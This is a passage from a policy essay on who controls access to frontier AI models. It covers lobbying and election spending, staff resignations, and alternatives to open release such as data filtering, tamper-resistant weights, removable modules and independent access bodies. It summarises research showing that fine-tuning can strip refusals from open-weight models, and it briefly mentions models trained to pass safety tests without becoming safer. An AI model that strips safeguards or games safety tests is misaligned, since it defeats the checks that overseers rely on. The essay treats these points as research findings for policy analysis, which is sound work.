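Meta spent slightly more on lobbying in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including data centres and, for Meta, social media, so they don't show how much either camp spent on open weights.

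Election spending was much larger. It went mostly through two networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed official filings and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it on one contest in New York.

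| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Large known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($40 million to the network's non-profit, barred from election use); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money raised, by its own account | $125 million | More than $80 million by 30 June, for the non-profit |
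| The New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, even though the network that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him. Sledge's total for the race is $21.3 million, which is about $2 million less than the sum of Stan's two figures, for unclear reasons. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

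The two networks don't match the two sides of the open-weights dispute. Andreessen defends open weights and Brockman is president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, yet both funded the network that opposes strict regulation. This makes it less likely that closed developers are jointly using safety rules to destroy open competition. OpenAI also asks for mandatory federal rules, but Brockman has financed a campaign against a politician who wrote mandatory state rules. OpenAI could answer that his money is his own and that it prefers federal rules to state ones. Even so, an outsider may reasonably trust its requests a little less.

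*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman called off a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. It also cites an analysis that found safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation. It isn't clear whether that figure includes Public First, so adding it to the others might count some money twice. Leading the Future's totals are uncertain too. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that the network had disclosed only $50 million of the $125 million it claimed to have raised, and pledges like Brockman's may explain part of the gap.

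In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, and many journalists wrote that the money would help elect candidates. Anthropic had barred that use. Government contractors may not make federal political contributions, and neither Anthropic nor the non-profit corrected the reports until Transformer asked whether the gift was lawful. Meanwhile, politicians believed a rich company was backing the candidates who wanted regulation. By the end of June the non-profit had raised over $80 million, a quarter of it in the last ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it stated the restriction plainly.

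Restricting Anthropic's donation to public education also matters less than it seems. American tax rules let the non-profit that receives it spend money on elections as long as this isn't its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives therefore lets the non-profit spend almost one more dollar from other donors on elections.

Besides making the donation, Anthropic promotes rules that would bind it and the measures on chips and distillation that would mostly hold back its competitors. The donation is partly a real cost in support of rules for itself and partly an investment in rules for others, and nobody outside the company can say in what proportion.

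### Employees who left

Two departures this autumn bear on whether people inside the companies believe the warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

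Both men gave up well-paid jobs, which suggests they were sincere, and it is hard to see how either gained commercially. Their resignations make it less plausible that the fear of catastrophe is just marketing, because staff wouldn't normally quit over a marketing story. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, put his personal estimate of extinction risk at over 10% within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. But the resignations also count against the companies as stewards, because people who had seen the work from inside, one of them while writing the safety reports, concluded that their employers weren't careful enough.

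Two people can't represent thousands of employees. Employees who leave in protest are more likely to speak publicly than those who are content, so outsiders hear a biased sample. Lambert also observes that the safety culture at the top laboratories was already well known and that Coxon's resignation became a national issue because of its timing. The burst of attention therefore didn't reflect how much new evidence had appeared. Neither man's criticism, as reported, was about open weights.

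On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He has a mild interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that hires the kind of researcher he was addressing. His appeal makes sense if careful employees mainly lend respectability to companies that would behave the same without them. Brockman's cancelled gift of $25 million suggests that they do more than that, since a staff revolt apparently helped to stop it, and employees who had resigned couldn't have taken part. But a company may listen to its best researchers only because some have already left and it fears losing more.

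The appeal also affects how long a good record remains informative. Most of the evidence for Anthropic's sincerity is about particular people: founders who held their views before they could profit from them, and staff who joined because of those views. If many of them left, outsiders would have to judge the company almost from scratch.

### The parties compared

Each entry below is a judgement on the public record, and "unknown" means that no reliable public evidence settles the point either way.

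| Party | Did the view precede the interest? | Does it bind itself? | Do private and public positions agree? | Has it paid a real cost? | Can outsiders check its evidence? | Would it accept a remedy that brings it no advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | It now asks for binding rules, after opposing some | Doubtful | Modest | Partly | Little evidence |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but it dropped an important promise | Mostly, with a long silence about its donation | Yes, of unknown size | Partly, on terms it largely sets | Limits on internal use, yes; publishing old weights, no |
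| Nvidia | No | No | Unknown | Some, on its own open models | Its models, yes; its lobbying, no | Not where its own software is concerned |
| Meta | No | No | Yes, and it admitted its commercial reasons | Some, on Llama | Llama, yes; Muse Spark, much less | Little evidence |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No | No | Unknown | Large donations by its founders | Little | Little evidence |
| Chinese developers | No | Z.ai, for two weeks | Unknown | Some lost sales | Their models, yes; their decisions, no | Unknown |

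Anthropic has the most evidence of sincerity, but it has also received the most scrutiny, which has turned up more evidence both for and against its sincerity. Advocates of openness do poorly on self-binding, partly because they mostly ask governments to leave them alone, which gives them few chances to accept a burden. They do better on outside checking, at least for the models themselves, since anyone can test published weights without permission.

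Across the table, a company's place in the race predicts fairly well whether it publishes its models' weights. Companies that are behind publish them, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese developers do now, while companies in the lead tend not to. OpenAI moved towards openness when DeepSeek caught up, and Meta moved away from openness when it hoped to lead. Self-interest explains this pattern, but so does caution, because a weaker model is safer to publish. The two explanations can be distinguished only when a company acts against its competitive interest. Anthropic did so in 2022, when it was behind and held back Claude anyway. No developer has yet done the opposite and published the weights of a model that was clearly the best in the world.

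## Could access be limited without leaving the decision to a few companies?

A company's motives matter less if someone else decides who gets access to a model, or if the model never had the dangerous ability. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early list of alternatives to open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought open-source software had done far more good than harm, but expected some future AI models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They argued that developers could still pursue many of the aims of openness by other means.

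| Proposal in 2023 | Has anyone tried it since? |
|---|---|
| Release models in stages | Yes: Z.ai with GLM-5.3 and, without ever publishing weights, Anthropic with its Mythos models |
| Give researchers and auditors special access | Partly: METR has seen private Anthropic data, by agreement with the company |
| Test what a model can do after retraining | Yes: OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss |
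| Agree on detailed standards for what to release and when | Developers have no common standard yet |
| Have governments enforce safety measures | Partly: American state laws on transparency, and the June order against Anthropic |
| Put development and release under democratic oversight | Hardly at all |

Companies have mostly taken up the proposals that leave them in charge.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

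A developer can remove documents about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on a filtered one. A program searched every document for a list of suspect terms. About 92% of documents passed, and a small AI model could then decide which of the rest to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second step and dropped every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

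The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

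Researchers now dispute how much protection filtering gives after release. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that an inexpensive change to the attack removed most of the filtered model's apparent advantage. The filtered model still contains less information about the subject at release, but an attacker may be able to add that information faster than the first study suggested. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during training more than doubles a model's resistance compared with filtering alone, though a better attack might reduce that gain too.

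Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from earlier studies that filtering training data works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. But removing a whole field takes a useful tool away from honest biologists. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter let too much through, and then have to retrain the model.

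The developer normally chooses which subjects to filter, but a regulator could publish the list instead. Everyone would get the same model, so nobody would have to decide which users to trust.

### Weights that resist tampering

Another approach is to train a model so that its refusals are hard to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against it. At least one kind worked on every model and left most of its general ability intact. The study tested refusals, so it doesn't show that filtering fails in the same way.

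Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive. If removing the safeguards cost $200,000 instead of $200, most petty criminals would give up, though a hostile government wouldn't. But one person who pays can publish the altered copy for everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls the effectiveness of such safeguards against real attacks uncertain, because researchers still struggle to test them reliably.

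### Removable modules

Filtering forces a developer to choose one version of a model for everybody. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a module, a small group of extra weights, to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the method updates the virology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes completely. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module, which the developer can delete.

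One training run with deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible versions of a model. Filtering the training data would need 16 runs. In the experiments, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore through retraining as filtered knowledge. Rosati's result makes that comparison less reassuring.

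The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, 560 times as many. Deleting a subject's module removed relatively more knowledge of that subject from larger models, which is encouraging, but they still had more of it than smaller models did. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products, and the researchers haven't yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions.

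The method could serve either side of the dispute. A developer could publish the general weights and withhold only the dangerous modules, giving everyone access to much more of a frontier model. Or it could keep everything private and sell modules to customers it approves of. Modules narrow the restriction, but someone still has to decide who gets them.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

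Moonshot has tried removing dangerous material from a very large open-weight model. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said that it had cut cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments but kept general coding skills. It had also trained a similar version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

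| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. There are two likely reasons the effect wasn't larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts probably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. Filtering may be easier in biology because more of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts.

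AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the cuts went further and put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which people could already download. But this is a moving baseline, so a company that uses it can publish a somewhat stronger model every few months. Moonshot also chose the standard, the test and the cuts itself, so we learn more from the experiment about what filtering can do than about who should control it.

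### Opening the weights later

A law could set a date on which a developer may publish a restricted model's weights, say six months after the first customers get access. Nobody would need to judge the developer or its users, so nobody could favour a friend. Defenders who have to wait would be worse off, and the main risk is choosing the wrong delay. Six months might be enough to fix the worst software flaws but far too short to prepare for a new biological threat. Two years would be safer, but the model would be obsolete by the time it was released.

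The alternative is to wait until defences are ready before publishing a model's weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes starting with a service for vetted defenders, letting some of them retrain the model on the company's servers, giving safety researchers access to its internal workings, and then opening a monitored service to the public. The company may then publish the weights, but this wouldn't be automatic. At each step, it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company hasn't yet said what evidence would be enough to proceed or what would make it stop. It also sells hosted retraining through its product Tinker, so it would earn money from one of the stages before publication.

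A condition such as "when defences are ready" can also postpone release indefinitely, since maintainers of open-source software already have a backlog of several years. A better rule might allow the weights to be published on a fixed date unless an outside body shows, in a published decision, that defenders need more time, with each extension lasting at most three months. This would put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes something similar, with open models allowed by default and restricted only if less burdensome measures can't deal with an unacceptable risk. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, restriction seems the wiser default, because one mistaken release could do more harm than many unnecessary delays.

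None of this affects a developer that never wants to publish. Only a duty to publish, or a bargain such as the antitrust safe harbour that the Manhattan Institute proposes, would affect such a developer.

### An independent body that grants access

Some models may be too dangerous to publish but useful enough that some people outside the company should have access. For these models, an independent body could vet applicants instead of the developer. It would publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons and hear appeals, and the developer would have to give access to anyone it approved. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets up a similar system for social media research. National regulators decide which researchers may obtain certain data from very large platforms, and the platforms have to provide it.

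A hypothetical case shows how the two systems would differ for AI. A security firm with 12 employees protects the computers of several hospitals. It finds signs of a break-in and wants to use a restricted model to trace the attack and find the flaw that allowed it.

If the developer decides, the firm fills in a form describing its work and clients. An employee who knows the firm might approve it the same afternoon. If nobody knows it, the request may wait for weeks behind those of larger customers. The developer might also refuse without giving a reason, and the firm could then only apply to another developer.

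If an independent body decides, the firm has to show that it is a registered business, that named employees will use the model on secure computers, and that the hospitals have agreed to the work. The body has ten working days to decide an ordinary application and one day to decide an emergency one. Emergency access lasts a week. An approval is valid with every developer. If the body refuses, it names the criterion the firm failed, and a separate panel hears any appeal. The developer may still cut the firm off immediately if it sees signs of an attack, but it has to report the decision, and the body can overrule it.

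| | The developer decides | An independent body decides |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for a firm it knows, perhaps weeks for a stranger | One day in an emergency, or no wait if the firm enrolled earlier |
| Privacy | The developer learns who the clients are and sees the firm's requests | The body learns who the clients are, and the developer still sees the requests |
| Bias | Towards large customers, partners and firms that don't criticise it | Towards firms that are good at paperwork or have friends on the panel |
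| Accountability | The firm can complain or go elsewhere | The firm gets reasons and an appeal, and the public can see how often each type of applicant succeeds |

The independent body is clearly more accountable than the developer and probably less biased, though the developer can be faster when it wants to be. Neither system solves the privacy problem, and the independent body makes it worse by keeping a central list of who is investigating what, which spies and criminals would want to steal.

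Both systems also make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 firms apply and ten are fronts for criminals. A strict reviewer who rejects 90% of the fronts and 10% of the honest firms admits one front and turns away 99 honest firms. A lenient reviewer who rejects half the fronts and 1% of the honest firms admits five fronts and turns away about ten honest firms. A developer has a reason to be strict, because one criminal customer could cause a scandal, while rejecting 99 honest firms would cost it only some sales. Officials would feel the same pressure to be strict.

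Appeals correct only one of these errors. Honest firms can appeal a refusal, but nobody appeals against the approval of a front, so the body would also have to keep checking the users it has approved, which takes money. If applicants pay, small firms may not apply, and if a few developers pay most of the budget, the body may hesitate to annoy them.

### The same tests for open and closed models

A body that controls access needs to know which models are dangerous enough to restrict, and it shouldn't have to rely on the developer's own assessment. Lawmakers could set the limits, a public laboratory or a licensed company could run the tests, and an agency could act on the results. Under equal rules, the testers would assess every release by what an attacker could do with whatever the developer plans to make available.

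Public testers already examine both kinds of model. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the institute can't block a release. American rules don't yet treat the two kinds equally, since the administration has reportedly refused to safety-test open-weight models.

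Testers can also mix safety with politics. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, has compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with Chinese models on a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party. A customer might want to know whether a model repeats Chinese propaganda, but this is unrelated to whether it can help someone build a weapon. A tester that publishes both kinds of result should keep them separate, or Chinese developers will have good reason to call a failed safety test political.

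Good testing is expensive because it takes a lot of computing power and the same experts the companies want to hire. The tests also go out of date quickly, and passing an old one may create false confidence.

### Public computing power and public models

Governments can also reduce dependence on a few companies by paying for alternatives. They can buy computing power and lend it to universities and small firms, with a scientific panel choosing the projects. They can fund models too. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters. It shows that public institutions can build and publish a model, but it isn't close to the frontier.

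Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay developers that publish a frontier open-weight model meeting set criteria for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. This would make safety profitable for developers that struggle to raise money because they give their weights away. Hedlin thinks the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars. He also wants agencies that need customised models to prefer secure American open-weight ones, which would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.

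Under this scheme, the government would decide what counts as safe, and developers would compete to achieve it. The scheme could go wrong if officials wrote the criteria to suit a favoured bidder, or if developers trained their models to pass the tests without making them safer. It would also spend a lot of public money on open weights before anyone has shown that tamper resistance works at this scale. The government could reduce that risk by withholding part of the payment until outside experts had spent several months trying to break the safeguards.

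A government that buys a large stock of chips for public use only once will fall behind companies that buy more every year, because chips age quickly. Its machines could still support independent testing and safety research, which need far less computing power than training a frontier model.

### International agreement

National rules can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a dangerous model. An international agreement could start with China and the United States, which produce most of the strongest models, and add other countries later. Governments would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them and how to check that nobody cheats. Checking is easy for models with published weights, which anyone can test, but very hard for models that a state keeps secret.

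Hedlin argues that American open-weight models would make a deal with China easier, because both countries would then accept similar limits on similar products. Without such models, a US proposal could look like an attempt to hold back China's industry. He also suggests sharing new safeguards with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. China has shown some interest in limits. AsiaOne reports that in October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware and restrictions on tools that find software flaws. An export ban, however, would still let China build hacking tools for its own use.

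On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Independent checks could let countries without frontier models learn about the dangers without relying on the companies. The compact doesn't exist yet, and its announced subjects don't include who should have access to restricted models.

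Even a successful agreement would take years to negotiate, and models would keep improving in the meantime. It could also move control from a few companies to a few governments. A country that can't build its own frontier model would gain little if the United States and China decided together what it could download.

### Can public bodies be trusted with this power?

Officials can abuse control over access too, although critics of corporate control sometimes write as if a public body would solve the problem. Officials could refuse access to a newspaper that investigates the government, or demand the list of everyone who has applied. The secrecy of the June order against Anthropic shows that they don't always explain their decisions either. Industry can also capture a public body, and a permit system gives established companies a reason to try.

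A single public body is worse than several companies in one respect, because an applicant it rejects has nowhere else to go. Lawmakers could license several competing bodies, but applicants would then look for the most lenient one, and a criminal would need to fool only one of them. It may be better to divide the work, with one body testing the models, another approving users, and a court reviewing both. Davidson and his co-authors recommend spreading access among independent parties to prevent coups, and the same reasoning applies to the power to grant access.

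Filtering and deleted modules avoid some of this danger, since nobody has to approve who downloads a model that lacks the harmful knowledge. A government could still misuse its influence over what developers leave out, for example by adding encryption or the history of a protest movement to the list of dangerous subjects. The list should therefore be public and short, and it should expire every few years unless the legislature renews it.
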